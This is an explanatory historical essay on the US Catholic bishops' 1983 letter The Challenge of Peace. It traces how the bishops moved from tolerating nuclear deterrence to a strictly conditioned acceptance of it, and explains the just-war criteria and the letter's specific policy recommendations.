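# The conditional moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence in the US Catholic bishops' 1983 letter

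## The letter, its authors and the moral terms it uses

*The Challenge of Peace* is a teaching letter on war and nuclear weapons that the US National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted in Chicago on 3 May 1983. Its best-known verdict is a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence". Under this verdict, a government may keep nuclear weapons for the time being to prevent an attack, provided it treats them as a step toward disarmament and never as a lasting basis for peace.

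The verdict drew attention far outside the Church, partly because of who gave it. In *Bishops and the Bomb*, a November 1982 Time report on the draft, Richard Ostling wrote that the letter was meant for 51 million American Catholics. He recalled that their bishops had until recently been "almost jingoistic" in backing US foreign policy. Now, in front of television cameras, they were challenging a strategy that every administration had relied on since the start of the nuclear age. The following spring, as the final revision went out to the bishops, Time's *Roman Catholic leaders again criticize U.S. nuclear arms policy* described the letter as a sweeping critique of American strategy that came just as President Reagan was in an international struggle over the issue.

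### A bishops' conference and a pastoral letter

A Catholic bishop usually governs the Church in one territory, his diocese, or assists the bishop who does. A bishops' conference is a standing assembly through which a country's bishops act together. In 1966, as Ostling explains, the American bishops divided their work between a strictly church body, the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, and a civic and service agency, the United States Catholic Conference. This arrangement was still in place in 1983.

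A pastoral letter is a teaching document that bishops address to their people. It is not a law, and its parts carry different degrees of authority. The bishops wrote this one for both Catholics and the wider American public, so in much of it they argue from moral rules that readers without their faith could also accept.

### Why the bishops took up the subject

The bishops authorised work on the letter at their annual meeting in November 1980. US-Soviet relations had worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the year before. The US Senate had not ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and Reagan had just won the presidency on a promise to speed up the American build-up. According to Ostling, the belligerent tone of his campaign made many bishops fear that the new administration might blunder into nuclear war.

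The bishops also had older motives. They had called for an end to the Vietnam War only in 1971, and a senior Vatican official told Ostling that many of them felt they had spoken too late and might now be compensating. The Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling had led them to campaign politically, and Archbishop Joseph Bernardin of Chicago argued that nobody who condemns abortion as the unjust taking of life can stay indifferent to nuclear war. John Coleman, a Jesuit sociologist, theorized that the bishops needed to win back credibility with lay Catholics who were ignoring the ban on birth control.

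The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying new nuclear weapons, took place mostly after the bishops had started work. Ostling describes an antinuclear wave in Western Europe and the United States that strengthened a commitment they had already made. Much of the talk about winning a nuclear war also came after they had started. Officials of the new administration spoke of "prevailing" in one, and the bishops, who had a draft by then, answered directly. In the final text they opposed all rhetoric of "winnable" nuclear wars and of surviving a nuclear exchange.

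### The committee and the vote

Archbishop John Roach of St. Paul and Minneapolis, the conference's president, chose five bishops whose views spanned the debate. Bernardin, who worked patiently toward compromise, chaired the committee. Thomas Gumbleton, an auxiliary (assistant) bishop in Detroit, headed the American branch of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement with strong pacifist leanings, to which 57 American bishops belonged. John O'Connor ran the Church's ministry to the armed forces. The Catholic Register newspaper records that he had been a Navy chaplain from 1952 to 1979, including four years as chief of chaplains, and held the rank of rear admiral. Gumbleton told an interviewer long afterwards that he and O'Connor "were at opposite ends of the spectrum." Daniel Reilly of Norwich, Connecticut, and George Fulcher of Columbus, Ohio, were moderates. Two members of religious orders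 also took part but had no vote.

Father J. Bryan Hehir, who directed the bishops' office for international justice and peace and had studied under Henry Kissinger at Harvard, did most of the staff work. Conservatives complained that he and his colleagues were writing the bishops' opinions for them, an idea Bernardin called demeaning.

From July 1981 the committee held 14 hearings and heard 36 witnesses, by Ostling's count. They included Caspar Weinberger, the serving secretary of defense, his predecessor Harold Brown, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated arms limits with Moscow, as well as theologians, physicians and peace protesters. How far the letter relies on this testimony was disputed. The bishops cited expert witnesses for the claim that commanders would probably lose control of a nuclear battle, but *The Phenomenon of Rhetoric*, a critical article in Crisis Magazine, reports that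 the footnote contains only quotations from published works. Of the seven authors cited there, two had testified, Brown and Smith. The final text keeps the same arrangement, with one note referring the reader to the quotations in another. The criticism of the footnote is fair, but it does less to weaken the claim, since the published statements make the same point and come from people such as Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense.

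The White House lobbied hard to influence the letter. When the first draft leaked in June 1982, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote to fellow Catholics asking them to press the administration's case on the bishops. Weinberger sent Bernardin a statement in September, and in October Vernon Walters, a retired general working for the State Department, went to Rome to brief the pope. Ostling judged that none of this changed the bishops' or the pope's view. The text did change between drafts, as the next section describes. It also grew from 66 pages in the first draft to 150 in the final document, according to the Catholic magazine America.

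The bishops approved the letter by 238 votes to 9 after a debate that ran from 1 to 3 May 1983. Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say No to Nuclear Arms* reported the count at the time, and Fahey (2022) repeats it in *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*. Time magazine had put the number of American bishops at 365, so roughly two thirds of them voted, about 96 per cent of them in favour.

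### Discrimination and proportionality

The letter's moral reasoning comes from the just-war tradition, which Catholics trace to St. Augustine, around the year 400, and which Thomas Aquinas and others developed. It begins with a presumption against harming anyone, even an enemy. Force is justified only to protect the innocent, and only if it passes a series of tests. Some tests concern the decision to fight at all, such as whether the cause is just and whether peaceful means have run out. Two rules govern how a war is fought, and the bishops rely mainly on these in their argument about nuclear weapons.

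Discrimination is the rule that no one may ever attack non-combatants directly. Suppose a general is besieging a capital whose government will not surrender, and a nearby market town has no garrison or arms works. Shelling the town might make the government surrender within a week and save thousands of soldiers. It would still break the rule, because the plan would work by killing the townspeople. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops admitted that the line between combatants and non-combatants is not always clear, and they left open how to judge a munitions factory in the middle of a city. But they held that no definition of combatants could include schoolchildren, hospital patients, farmers or the average worker whose products have no direct military purpose.

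Proportionality requires that the harm done, including unintended harm, not exceed the good defended. Suppose an enemy radar stands on the roof of a block of flats that houses three hundred people. A pilot who bombs it is aiming at a military object, and so respects discrimination. If destroying the radar would only save his squadron a detour, three hundred deaths would be disproportionate and he must not bomb it. If the radar is guiding bombers toward a city of a million people, bombing it may well be proportionate. The bishops granted that such judgments are always open to dispute, though they thought some cases were clear. They also applied the rule to whole wars. In 1971 they had concluded that the war in Vietnam had become so destructive that continuing it could not be justified.

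The Second Vatican Council, which brought the world's Catholic bishops to Rome between 1962 and 1965, declared in its Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World that any act of war "aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities" is a crime against God and man. The American bishops built on this, concluding that the prohibition binds a nuclear power even after its own cities have been hit, and that no Christian may carry out an order to strike back at the enemy's people. The council had made no specific judgment on deterrence. The American bishops were trying to reach one, and the prohibition made this harder, because the simplest way to deter an enemy is to threaten exactly what the council had condemned.

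### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable. By later estimates, the United States had somewhat more than 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1983 and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000. The bishops counted four other countries with nuclear weapons.

The threat works only if enough of a country's weapons would survive an enemy's initial attack. The weapons it could still fire back are its retaliatory force, and missiles on submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's retaliatory force before it can be fired.

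Strategists worried that accurate missiles with many warheads would encourage a first strike. Suppose each side has a hundred missiles in fixed underground silos, with one warhead apiece. An attacker needs at least one warhead for every enemy silo, so he would have to fire all his missiles, and a few misses would leave him facing retaliation with nothing in reserve. If every missile instead carries ten accurate warheads, ten missiles can threaten all hundred silos, and the attacker keeps ninety. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its own missiles. The MX, a new American missile of the period, carried ten warheads, and the bishops noted that several experts classed it among the weapons that seem useful mainly in a first strike.

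First use is different from a first strike. It means being the first to fire any nuclear weapon, even a single short-range one against advancing tanks. NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe, kept that option open because Soviet conventional forces were stronger.

Counterforce targeting aims at military forces, such as missile silos, bases and command posts. Counter-population targeting aims at cities and the people in them, and so breaks the rule of discrimination outright. The bishops considered counterforce targeting preferable for protecting civilians. But it also threatens the enemy's retaliatory weapons, which can make a first strike look possible and war more likely.

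Counterforce targeting may spare far fewer people than its name suggests. Clark assured Bernardin in January 1983 that the United States "does not target the Soviet civilian population as such". But the bishops had learned that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow and some 40,000 across the Soviet Union. Administration officials conceded to them that deaths in any substantial exchange would be almost indistinguishable from those of a deliberate attack on cities. Clark's assurance therefore met the requirement of discrimination, at least on paper, but did not address proportionality. The bishops wrote that excusing a weapon that "indirectly" killed a million people who happened to live near a military target would be a perverted policy or moral casuistry.

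### How much authority each part carries

Many Catholics thought that bishops should not go into such detail. Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher and perhaps the letter's most quoted opponent, accused them of hubris. Quentin Quade of Marquette University read Vatican II as leaving principles to the clergy and their application to lay people. Bishop Edward O'Rourke of Peoria also doubted that he and his colleagues could tell a president how to escape the world's danger. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, disagreed with the bishops about deterrence but thought they had as much right to comment as anybody else.

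The bishops answered the objection by explaining, in paragraphs 8 to 10 of the letter, that their statements do not all have the same moral authority. Some passages restate universally binding moral principles, such as non-combatant immunity (the protection that discrimination gives to civilians) and proportionality. Others reaffirm statements of recent popes and the teaching of Vatican II. When applying principles to specific cases, the bishops said they were making prudential judgments, which depend on circumstances that can change or that people of good will can interpret differently. These judgments do not bind in conscience, though Catholics owe them serious consideration. The bishops' example is their treatment of "no first use", the proposal that NATO give up the option of using nuclear weapons first. A later paragraph, which also appears in USCCB's *Excerpts from The Challenge of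 Peace* (1983), explains more generally that the Church's teaching authority has less force on technical means than on principles or ends.

Paragraph 186, which contains the verdict on deterrence, shows how much authority that verdict has. In June 1982 Pope John Paul II had judged that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step toward disarmament. The bishops reached their strictly conditioned acceptance by taking his evaluation and "applying it through our own prudential judgments". The verdict therefore does not bind conscience, although it rests on teachings with more authority. The ban on intending to kill the innocent is a universal principle. The pope's evaluation is papal teaching, though the bishops did not specify exactly how far such a statement binds Catholics. The bishops relied on their own reading of the facts when they judged that the American arsenal of 1983 could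 meet the test.

A Catholic could therefore reject the bishops' verdict on deterrence without denying any binding principle. A member of Pax Christi might think the bishops should have condemned deterrence altogether, and a missile officer might find their conditions too strict, but neither was free to approve of destroying a city in reprisal. Because the bishops' acceptance depended on their reading of the circumstances, a change in circumstances could undo it without any change in principle.

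## From tolerating deterrence to accepting it on conditions, 1976 to 1983

In January 1983 Bernardin's committee was still proposing only that Catholics tolerate the American nuclear deterrent. In May the bishops accepted it, under strict conditions. In Catholic moral argument, tolerating something and accepting it are different judgments.

### Approval, acceptance, toleration, condemnation

Suppose a country's hospitals depend on blood they buy from prisoners. A health minister who approves of the trade thinks it is good and does not want to end it. If he accepts it, he thinks it is permissible as things stand, perhaps only for a time and under rules. If he tolerates it, he thinks it is wrong but lets it go on because patients would die if it stopped tomorrow. If he condemns it, he thinks nobody may continue it.

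No council, pope or American bishops' statement of these years approved of nuclear deterrence, so the dispute was over whether to accept, tolerate or condemn it. The difference between acceptance and toleration mattered most to Catholics who worked with the weapons, such as missile officers. If the bishops accepted deterrence, a missile officer did nothing wrong while he kept to their conditions, but if they only tolerated it, he took part every day in something wrong that they had declined to forbid.

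### Vatican II and the statements of 1976

In 1963 Pope John XXIII called for a ban on nuclear weapons in his letter *Pacem in Terris* (Peace on Earth). Nebel and Giudetti, in *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church Regarding Nuclear Deterrence*, point out that he also conceded twice, in passing, that governments kept such weapons to deter attack. Two years later the bishops at the Second Vatican Council discussed deterrence openly but declined to judge it. They observed that many people regarded the arms build-up as the most effective way of keeping "peace of a sort". "Whatever be the case with this method of deterrence", they warned, the arms race was no safe road to a steady peace.

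Ostling reported that American and European bishops had persuaded the council to accept deterrence "grudgingly". The council did not go that far, since it recorded what many people believed about deterrence without adopting the belief. Hollenbach, a Jesuit theologian who surveyed the Catholic debate while the American bishops were drafting their letter, also found no firm conclusion in the council's words in *Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear War* (1982). The bishops Ostling describes may have persuaded the council only to avoid condemning deterrence.

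American bishops started to fill the gap in 1976. That January Archbishop Peter Gerety of Newark told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that possessing nuclear weapons for deterrence "may possibly be legitimated as the lesser of two evils". Even this was questionable, he added, unless the country treated deterrence as an "interim expedient" and made extraordinary efforts to negotiate reductions. Gerety tied the moral standing of deterrence to disarmament six years before the pope did. J. Brian Benestad, a theologian at the University of Scranton, quotes the testimony in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*. He complains that Gerety ignored the deception involved, because weapons that a government never means to use deter an enemy only if the enemy believes it would use them.

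In November 1976 the whole bishops' conference adopted *To Live in Christ Jesus*, a pastoral letter on the moral life in general. Its short passage on war shaped the later debate by stating that it was wrong not only to attack civilian populations but also "to threaten to attack them as part of a strategy of deterrence". Ostling traces this position to the traditional teaching that intending an evil act is as wrong as committing it.

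The sentence covers threats against civilians but leaves open threats against armies or missile bases. The bishops also did not say whether possessing nuclear weapons was wrong. In 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops described the 1976 letter as dealing with "declaratory policy", meaning what a government announces about its weapons rather than what it plans to do with them. A president could apparently have complied with the sentence by no longer threatening cities, even if he kept every warhead.

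### Cardinal Krol before the Senate

Cardinal John Krol, the archbishop of Philadelphia, addressed possession directly on 6 September 1979, when he spoke for the United States Catholic Conference, again before the Foreign Relations Committee, in favour of ratifying SALT II. He repeated that using strategic nuclear weapons was wrong, and said that declaring an intention to use them was wrong too. But he held that Catholics could tolerate possessing them as the lesser of two evils while negotiations made real progress toward reducing and finally eliminating them. If that hope disappeared, the Church's attitude "would almost certainly have to shift to one of uncompromising condemnation" of both possession and use.

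Krol's position was toleration in the strict sense. He thought the deterrent was an evil but put up with it because he feared that giving it up unilaterally would be more dangerous. He also told the senators what would probably happen if his condition was not met, which the bishops did not do in 1983.

By mid-1982 most American bishops held Krol's position, at least tentatively, according to *Nuclear Deterrence Morality* (Winters, 1982), a comparison of the teachings of bishops in seven Western countries. A smaller group was uneasy about keeping the arsenal at all. Archbishop Raymond Hunthausen of Seattle was withholding half his federal income tax in protest, and Bishop Leroy Matthiesen of Amarillo had urged Catholics at a local nuclear weapons plant to consider resigning.

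Krol's use of toleration drew two serious objections. Germain Grisez, a Catholic moral philosopher, said Krol had turned toleration into a justification for one's own wrongdoing. In the hospital example, the minister can tolerate the trade, but the director who pays the prisoners cannot, because he is carrying it on himself. The United States was in the director's position because it built, manned and aimed its own missiles.

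Hollenbach had a more practical complaint. In December 1979, three months after Krol testified, NATO ministers approved the deployment of 572 new missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate over the Soviet missiles that had prompted the decision. The plan seemed to meet Krol's condition. But 108 of the new missiles were Pershing IIs, which could hit Moscow five or six minutes after launch. Hollenbach feared that the Soviet Union would respond by preparing to fire its own missiles on warning alone. A government could therefore keep negotiating, as Krol required, while making nuclear war more likely.

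He wanted the bishops to judge particular policies, because in his view there is no such thing as deterrence in the abstract. He thought any new policy should make nuclear war less likely than the existing one did and make arms reductions easier to reach. If talks broke down, the Church should oppose whatever policy had caused the breakdown. A blanket condemnation, he thought, would remove the Church from the debate when its voice was most needed.

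### John Paul II's sentence of June 1982

On 11 June 1982 Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read a papal message to a United Nations special session on disarmament. In *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, John Paul II (1982) allowed that "in current conditions" deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided it was "certainly not as an end in itself" but "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament". He added that nobody should be satisfied with this minimum, since it was always open to "the real danger of explosion".

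The current conditions were the ones he had just described, in which two armed camps distrusted each other and the world lacked the kind of authority above the nations that John XXIII had hoped for. If those conditions changed, whether deterrence was morally acceptable would be an open question again.

Deterrence based on balance ruled out a drive for superiority. The pope quoted his predecessor Paul VI, who said in 1978 that each side in a balance of power seeks a margin of advantage for fear of falling behind. John Paul thought this tendency still prevailed in 1982, perhaps more strongly than before. He therefore permitted a kind of deterrence that, by his own account, the superpowers were moving away from.

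He refused to treat deterrence as an end in itself, so it could not be permanent. He wanted total, mutual disarmament under effective controls. That August he told a meeting of scientists that the logic of deterrence could not be "considered a final goal".

The words about a step toward disarmament are the hardest to apply. They might mean that arsenals must be shrinking, or only that governments must keep their weapons with disarmament as the purpose. Nebel and Giudetti take the stricter view, in which deterrence is legitimate only when tied to concrete measures. But John Paul opened his message by comparing 1982 with the previous special session four years earlier, and found very little improvement. If he had required visible progress, he would have had to call the existing deterrence unacceptable in the same message. Either he was asking for a serious purpose rather than results, or he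 was stating a standard without claiming that anyone met it. He never said that the American or the Soviet arsenal met it, and left that judgment to others.

The verb is also cautious. "Still" implies that the permission could end. "May" allows a judgment without requiring it, and the pope did not say who should make it. A bishop who examined the arsenals and found deterrence unacceptable would not have contradicted him. The Arms Control Association's *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next* describes the formula as an "interim ethic".

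Casaroli spoke in French, and several English versions soon appeared. Crisis Magazine (1982) compared them in its first issue, and complained that the press gallery had been almost empty and that no major American newspaper had covered the speech. In the United Nations translation, deterrence "may still be deemed to be morally acceptable", while the unofficial version that the bishops later quoted has "judged" instead of "deemed". A United Nations press summary weakened "may" to "might". Two weeks later the Catholic documentary service Origins printed an independent translation with the phrase "dissuasion based on equilibrium", which the magazine thought was softer still.

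Most of this is minor. "Dissuasion" is the French word for deterrence, although an English reader may hear something gentler in it. But Casaroli's choice of article does bear on the meaning. He said *une dissuasion*, "a deterrence", where a French speaker discussing the policy in general would more naturally say *la dissuasion*. This fits the reading that the pope was describing one acceptable form of deterrence and leaving others out. The translators had no choice on the point that mattered most to the Americans, because the French adjective is also *acceptable*.

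### From the first draft to the final vote

The first draft of the American letter reached the bishops at about the time of Casaroli's speech. The committee took its argument on deterrence from Krol, including the ideas that deterrence is a lesser evil and that tolerating it depends on negotiations.

In the second draft, which the bishops discussed for four days in Washington that November, the committee quoted John Paul's sentence as a basis for its own judgment but did not adopt his word "acceptable". It called deterrence a "sinful situation", because threatening or intending to use strategic nuclear weapons against civilians was immoral, but still spoke of tolerating it. Krol's test still applied. The Tablet (1982), a British Catholic weekly, explained that everything depended on whether there was hope of meaningful results from negotiations. Christianity Today's *Bishops Debate Bomb*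 (1982) told evangelical readers that the bishops "reject the government's policy of deterrence".

Krol knew that he and the pope had used different words, and he preferred his own. "With due deference," he said, "the word 'tolerable' is more precise" than "acceptable", because to tolerate is to live passively with something unsatisfactory for the sake of a greater good. Benestad argued that John Paul had never called deterrence wrong, so the committee was citing his authority for a view he did not hold, and should admit it. If the bishops really thought the main elements of American policy immoral, he added, it would be more consistent to call deterrence intolerable.

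Krol had warned that the Church's attitude would "almost certainly" have to become one of condemnation. Phyllis Zagano, who taught communications at Fordham University, reported in Crisis Magazine that the first draft of the letter quoted him correctly but the second omitted "almost", which turned his forecast into a fixed commitment. Her complaint was fair, and the error mattered more than most because this was the only sentence setting out what the government stood to lose. In the final letter the bishops left out the warning and quoted other parts of Krol's testimony, in which he called for continuing reductions and the eventual end of nuclear deterrence.

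On 18 and 19 January 1983 members of the committee met European bishops at the Vatican. Accounts differ about whose idea the meeting was. Reuters credited the Americans in a dispatch that the New Zealand newspaper The Press ran as *Catholic bishops end their N-summit* (1983). Church sources in Rome told The Christian Science Monitor, for *US bishops doing A-paper hear Europeans' views*, that the Vatican had organised it so that the Europeans could comment on the letter's theology, and expected them to urge moderation.

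Bishops came from Italy, France, West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium, and their views differed. A Vatican official told Reuters that the French and West Germans were closer to the middle of the road than the Americans, while the English and Scots were nearer to the Americans. The Scots had gone further than most. Winters records that in March 1982 they declared it immoral even to threaten to use nuclear weapons. The bishops of England and Wales had admitted in 1980 that they could not yet give an authoritative judgment on every aspect of the matter.

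Bernardin said afterwards, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bishops end Vatican talks on A-arms pastoral letter*, that any differences were over how to apply the Church's principles, not the principles themselves. He told Reuters he expected no serious changes, only perhaps a firmer statement of the right to self-defence and more about US-Soviet relations. According to Christianity Today, the pope's recommendations to the committee that month included separating official teaching from its practical application, as the bishops did in the final letter.

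European pressure is easier to trace on the first use of nuclear weapons than on toleration. In March 1983 two West German legislators protested in *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops* (Crisis Magazine) that the second draft favoured a "time-worn Soviet demand" for renouncing first use. Benestad had noted that the draft did not call for stronger conventional forces to replace nuclear ones. In the final letter the bishops still urged NATO to move toward no first use, but "in tandem with" an adequate alternative defence. Reuters reported no similar request to change the word "tolerated". The committee dropped it between January and May, and the press accounts of the Vatican talks do not show who asked for the change.

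The third draft came out in April and, Time reported, addressed some of the criticism from conservatives and from Catholics abroad. In a recommendation on agreements about new nuclear weapons systems, the committee had changed "halt" to "curb". The freeze movement wanted a halt, whereas an administration could claim to curb new weapons while still building some. At the final meeting in Chicago the bishops restored "halt", which Christianity Today took as proof that they had not given in to the White House. The magazine did credit Reagan's officials with two smaller changes, in which the bishops acknowledged the administration's interest in arms control and recorded its stated opposition to targeting civilian populations.

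By restoring the word "halt", the bishops showed that they were willing to defy the administration on policy. The change has less bearing on their moral judgment of deterrence, because the recommendation was only one of six under paragraph 191, and a bishop could have voted for "halt" whether he accepted the deterrent or merely tolerated it.

### Whether the bishops softened their judgment

The official texts differ on two matters: threatening civilians with nuclear weapons, and keeping the weapons in order to deter.

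| Text | Threatening civilians | Keeping the weapons to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican II, 1965 | No verdict | No verdict |
| *To Live in Christ Jesus*, 1976 | Condemnation | No verdict |
| Krol's testimony, 1979 | Condemnation of any declared intent to use | Toleration while negotiations give hope |
| John Paul II, 1982 | No separate verdict | Acceptance, with qualifications |
| Second draft, 1982 | Condemnation | Toleration |
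| Final letter, 1983 | Condemnation of the intention to kill the innocent | Strictly conditioned acceptance |

Two changes support the view that the bishops retreated between 1976 and 1983. They replaced "toleration" with conditional acceptance, though Krol still thought "toleration" the more exact word after the pope had spoken. They also stopped repeating the 1976 sentence about threats. In paragraph 178 they forbade any intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence, but in paragraph 137 they treated threats as a question: "May a nation threaten what it may never do?"

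In paragraph 186, however, the bishops appealed to John Paul's evaluation. Nebel and Giudetti read the letter as following the pope and working out his conditions in detail, and Christianity Today judged that it stayed within Vatican policy. The letter also kept some of the idea of toleration. In paragraph 133 the bishops were certain that the nuclear relationship between the superpowers "should not exist", and in paragraph 192 they explained that they had withheld an outright condemnation only to acknowledge the role attributed to deterrence. Bishops did not always use the terms strictly. Nebel and Giudetti quote the German bishops, whose 1983 letter had allowed deterrence as a provisional measure, looking back in 2000 on a strategy that was "ethically tolerable only as a temporary response".

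The two readings are compatible, as the first column of the table helps to show. Deterrence depends on a threat, and a bishop who holds that the threat is wrong in itself can at most tolerate the policy. This is why Benestad found the second draft at odds with the papal sentence it quoted. To adopt the pope's word consistently, the bishops had to stop condemning the threat outright. By doing so, they moved into line with Rome and gave up the more severe position they had held since 1976.

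The bishops' conditions became easier to satisfy on some points but stricter on new weapons. When Weinberger answered the first draft in September 1982, he could point to the Geneva talks on reducing missiles, which was a respectable reply under Krol's test. The final letter also required him to show whether each new weapon made progressive disarmament more or less likely, a test much like the one Hollenbach had proposed.

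## The criteria that made the acceptance conditional

The bishops set out their conditions in six paragraphs, 186 to 191. In 186 they accepted deterrence conditionally but said it was not "adequate as a long-term basis for peace". In 187 they warned that they could not approve every weapon, doctrine or initiative that a government puts forward in the name of deterrence, and asked for "continual public scrutiny" of what the US government proposed. They gave their three criteria in 188. In 189 to 191 they applied these to American policy, naming three things they opposed and six measures they supported.

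A Catholic who accepted deterrence on the bishops' terms still had to judge each new missile or war plan by its purpose, by how much it added to the arsenal, and by whether it moved the superpowers toward or away from disarmament.

### Purpose, amount and direction

The criterion of purpose allows deterrence only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. The bishops argued that this rules out planning for long periods of repeated nuclear strikes and counterstrikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war. Suppose a president orders a bunker from which his staff could direct a nuclear war for six months, and a reserve of missiles to fire in the fifth month. He must be able to answer an attack in order to deter one, but it is hard to see what the reserved missiles add unless he expects to keep fighting.

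Some strategists thought that preparing to fight a prolonged nuclear war would greatly strengthen deterrence, because Soviet leaders might risk a war if they believed they could outlast the United States. The bishops knew this argument and rejected it, because such preparations encourage the belief that a country could fight a nuclear war with tolerable losses.

The word "only" was a problem for NATO, which also relied on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. The bishops rejected any first use of nuclear weapons. Yet in paragraph 156 they acknowledged that, until NATO built a better conventional defence, a Soviet attack was deterred partly by the fear that the fighting might turn nuclear by accident or miscalculation. In paragraph 185 they also described the permitted aim more broadly, as preventing nuclear use "or other actions which could lead directly to a nuclear exchange".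 A Soviet tank offensive in West Germany would surely be such an action. NATO's posture failed the narrow wording at once but could satisfy the broad one for a time. The broad reading fits the letter better, since the bishops gave NATO time to change.

The standard for the number of weapons is sufficiency, meaning that a country may have enough to deter but must not seek superiority. The bishops did not say how many warheads were enough, and nobody could have worked it out exactly, because the answer depends on what Soviet leaders feared. But they recommended a halt and deep cuts "in light of the present size and composition" of the two strategic arsenals, so they evidently thought both countries had more than enough, and the arsenals were so large that the exact number hardly mattered.

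Sufficiency can require fewer weapons than balance, which was John Paul II's word. If the Soviet Union adds five thousand warheads while American submarines stay hidden at sea, a government that wants balance may feel bound to match them, while one content with sufficiency builds nothing if its submarines can still retaliate. The bishops valued balance because it keeps either side from achieving superiority, and preventing superiority does not require equal numbers.

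The bishops derived both limits from the government's own declared aim, and the sentence stating each limit begins with "if", as in "if nuclear deterrence is our goal". A strategist with no interest in Catholic teaching could therefore accept both as a matter of consistency. He could also accept a modest, purely retaliatory force that his country kept forever, but the criterion of direction, which the bishops took from the pope, rules that out.

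Under this criterion, a government must use deterrence as a step toward progressive disarmament. It must judge each proposed addition to its strategic forces, and each change in doctrine, by whether it makes further steps "more or less likely". The test does not cover weapons already deployed. A president who bought no new weapons and negotiated nothing would not fail this test, but he would still violate the general requirement and ignore the warning in paragraph 189 that progress "must not be delayed".

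The test also concerns future progress on arms control and reduction. The superpowers had pledged in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to make serious efforts to control and reduce their arsenals, but the bishops wrote in paragraph 208 that "this promise has not been kept". If the bishops had required progress to have been made already, they would have had to condemn deterrence in the same letter that accepted it.

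### What the bishops opposed and what they recommended

In paragraph 190 the bishops opposed weapons that are likely to be vulnerable to attack and also have a "prompt hard-target kill" capability, the ability to quickly destroy a target as well protected as a missile silo. The combination is dangerous because it gives the weapon's owner a reason to fire it early in a crisis and the enemy a reason to destroy it before then. A bomber can destroy a silo, but it arrives hours later, when the missile inside may already have been launched. An accurate missile on a hidden submarine arrives quickly, but its owner can wait to fire it. The bishops opposed Soviet weapons of this kind for the same reason.

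This objection rests on stability, which is not one of the criteria in paragraph 188. The bishops had explained in paragraph 163 that deterrence is stable when each side can protect its retaliatory forces, and that it stays stable only if neither deploys weapons that appear to have a first-strike capability. This requirement can follow from the criterion of purpose, since a weapon that makes nuclear war more likely defeats the only aim for which the bishops allowed it. In practice, stability works as a further test, and in the hardest cases of 1983 it was easier to apply than the test of direction.

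The bishops also opposed strategic planning for a greater capacity to fight a nuclear war than deterrence needs, and proposals that lower the nuclear threshold, the point at which an army turns to nuclear weapons. They feared any blurring of the line between nuclear and conventional arms. Some of the short-range nuclear weapons in Europe were substantially smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and a commander with both these and ordinary artillery might come to think of the nuclear weapons as heavier shells.

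Paragraph 191 contains six recommendations:

1. Immediate, bilateral and verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems.
2. Negotiated deep cuts by both superpowers, particularly in destabilising weapons.
3. An early treaty banning all nuclear tests.
4. Removal by all parties of short-range nuclear weapons whose dangers are out of proportion to their deterrent value.
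5. Removal by all parties of nuclear weapons from places that an enemy would probably overrun early in a war, where officers would have to decide in a hurry whether to use them.
6. Stronger command and control, to prevent accidental or unauthorised use.

Five of the six recommendations needed the other side's cooperation. The United States could strengthen command and control on its own, but in paragraph 189 the bishops asked that more sophisticated control systems not become "mere hair triggers" for launching missiles automatically on warning of an attack. A network that prevents an unauthorized launch can also help a government launch within minutes, so an official who cites this recommendation still has to show what the equipment is for.

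The bishops encouraged the United States to take what they called independent initiatives, though they did not ask it to disarm alone. These were limited steps, taken for a fixed period in the hope of a Soviet response, that the United States could drop if none came. The bishops' example came from 1963, when President Kennedy announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, responded the following month by suggesting a partial ban on tests, which led to a treaty.

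### The MX and the Pershing II

In these paragraphs the bishops named specific missiles only in footnote 84, where they reported that "several experts in strategic theory" would put both the MX and the Pershing II among the weapons that seem useful mainly in a first strike. A Catholic could therefore join the bishops in opposing such weapons and still agree with other experts who disputed whether either missile was one of them.

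The dispute is harder to sustain over the MX. The administration planned to put this ten-warhead missile in existing silos, whose positions the Soviet Union knew. One Soviet warhead that hit a silo would destroy ten American warheads, so the missile was vulnerable as well as threatening. A mobile MX would have been less vulnerable and so would have fallen outside the exact words of paragraph 190, but not outside the broader rule in paragraph 163 against weapons that appear to have a first-strike capability.

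Direction is harder to judge, because supporters defended the MX as a bargaining chip, a missile to build or start building so that the Soviet Union would give up weapons in exchange. Two senators could both accept the bishops' criteria, apply them honestly, and still vote differently. One might vote for the MX because he thinks Soviet leaders never give up a missile for nothing and will negotiate seriously only when they have something to fear. The other might vote against it because he expects the Soviet Union to build more missiles in reply and doubts that any president will trade away the MX once American factories and air bases depend on it. They disagree about how two governments will behave over the next ten years, and bishops have no special knowledge of that.

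The Kennedy example gives the second senator some support, since restraint brought a response that time. But a government can resume testing much faster than it can build a missile it has cancelled, and one success in 1963 proves little about the Soviet Union of 1983. America (1983), in a May editorial, expected that Catholics used to more dogmatic guidance would be puzzled that bishops would let people of good will reach different conclusions.

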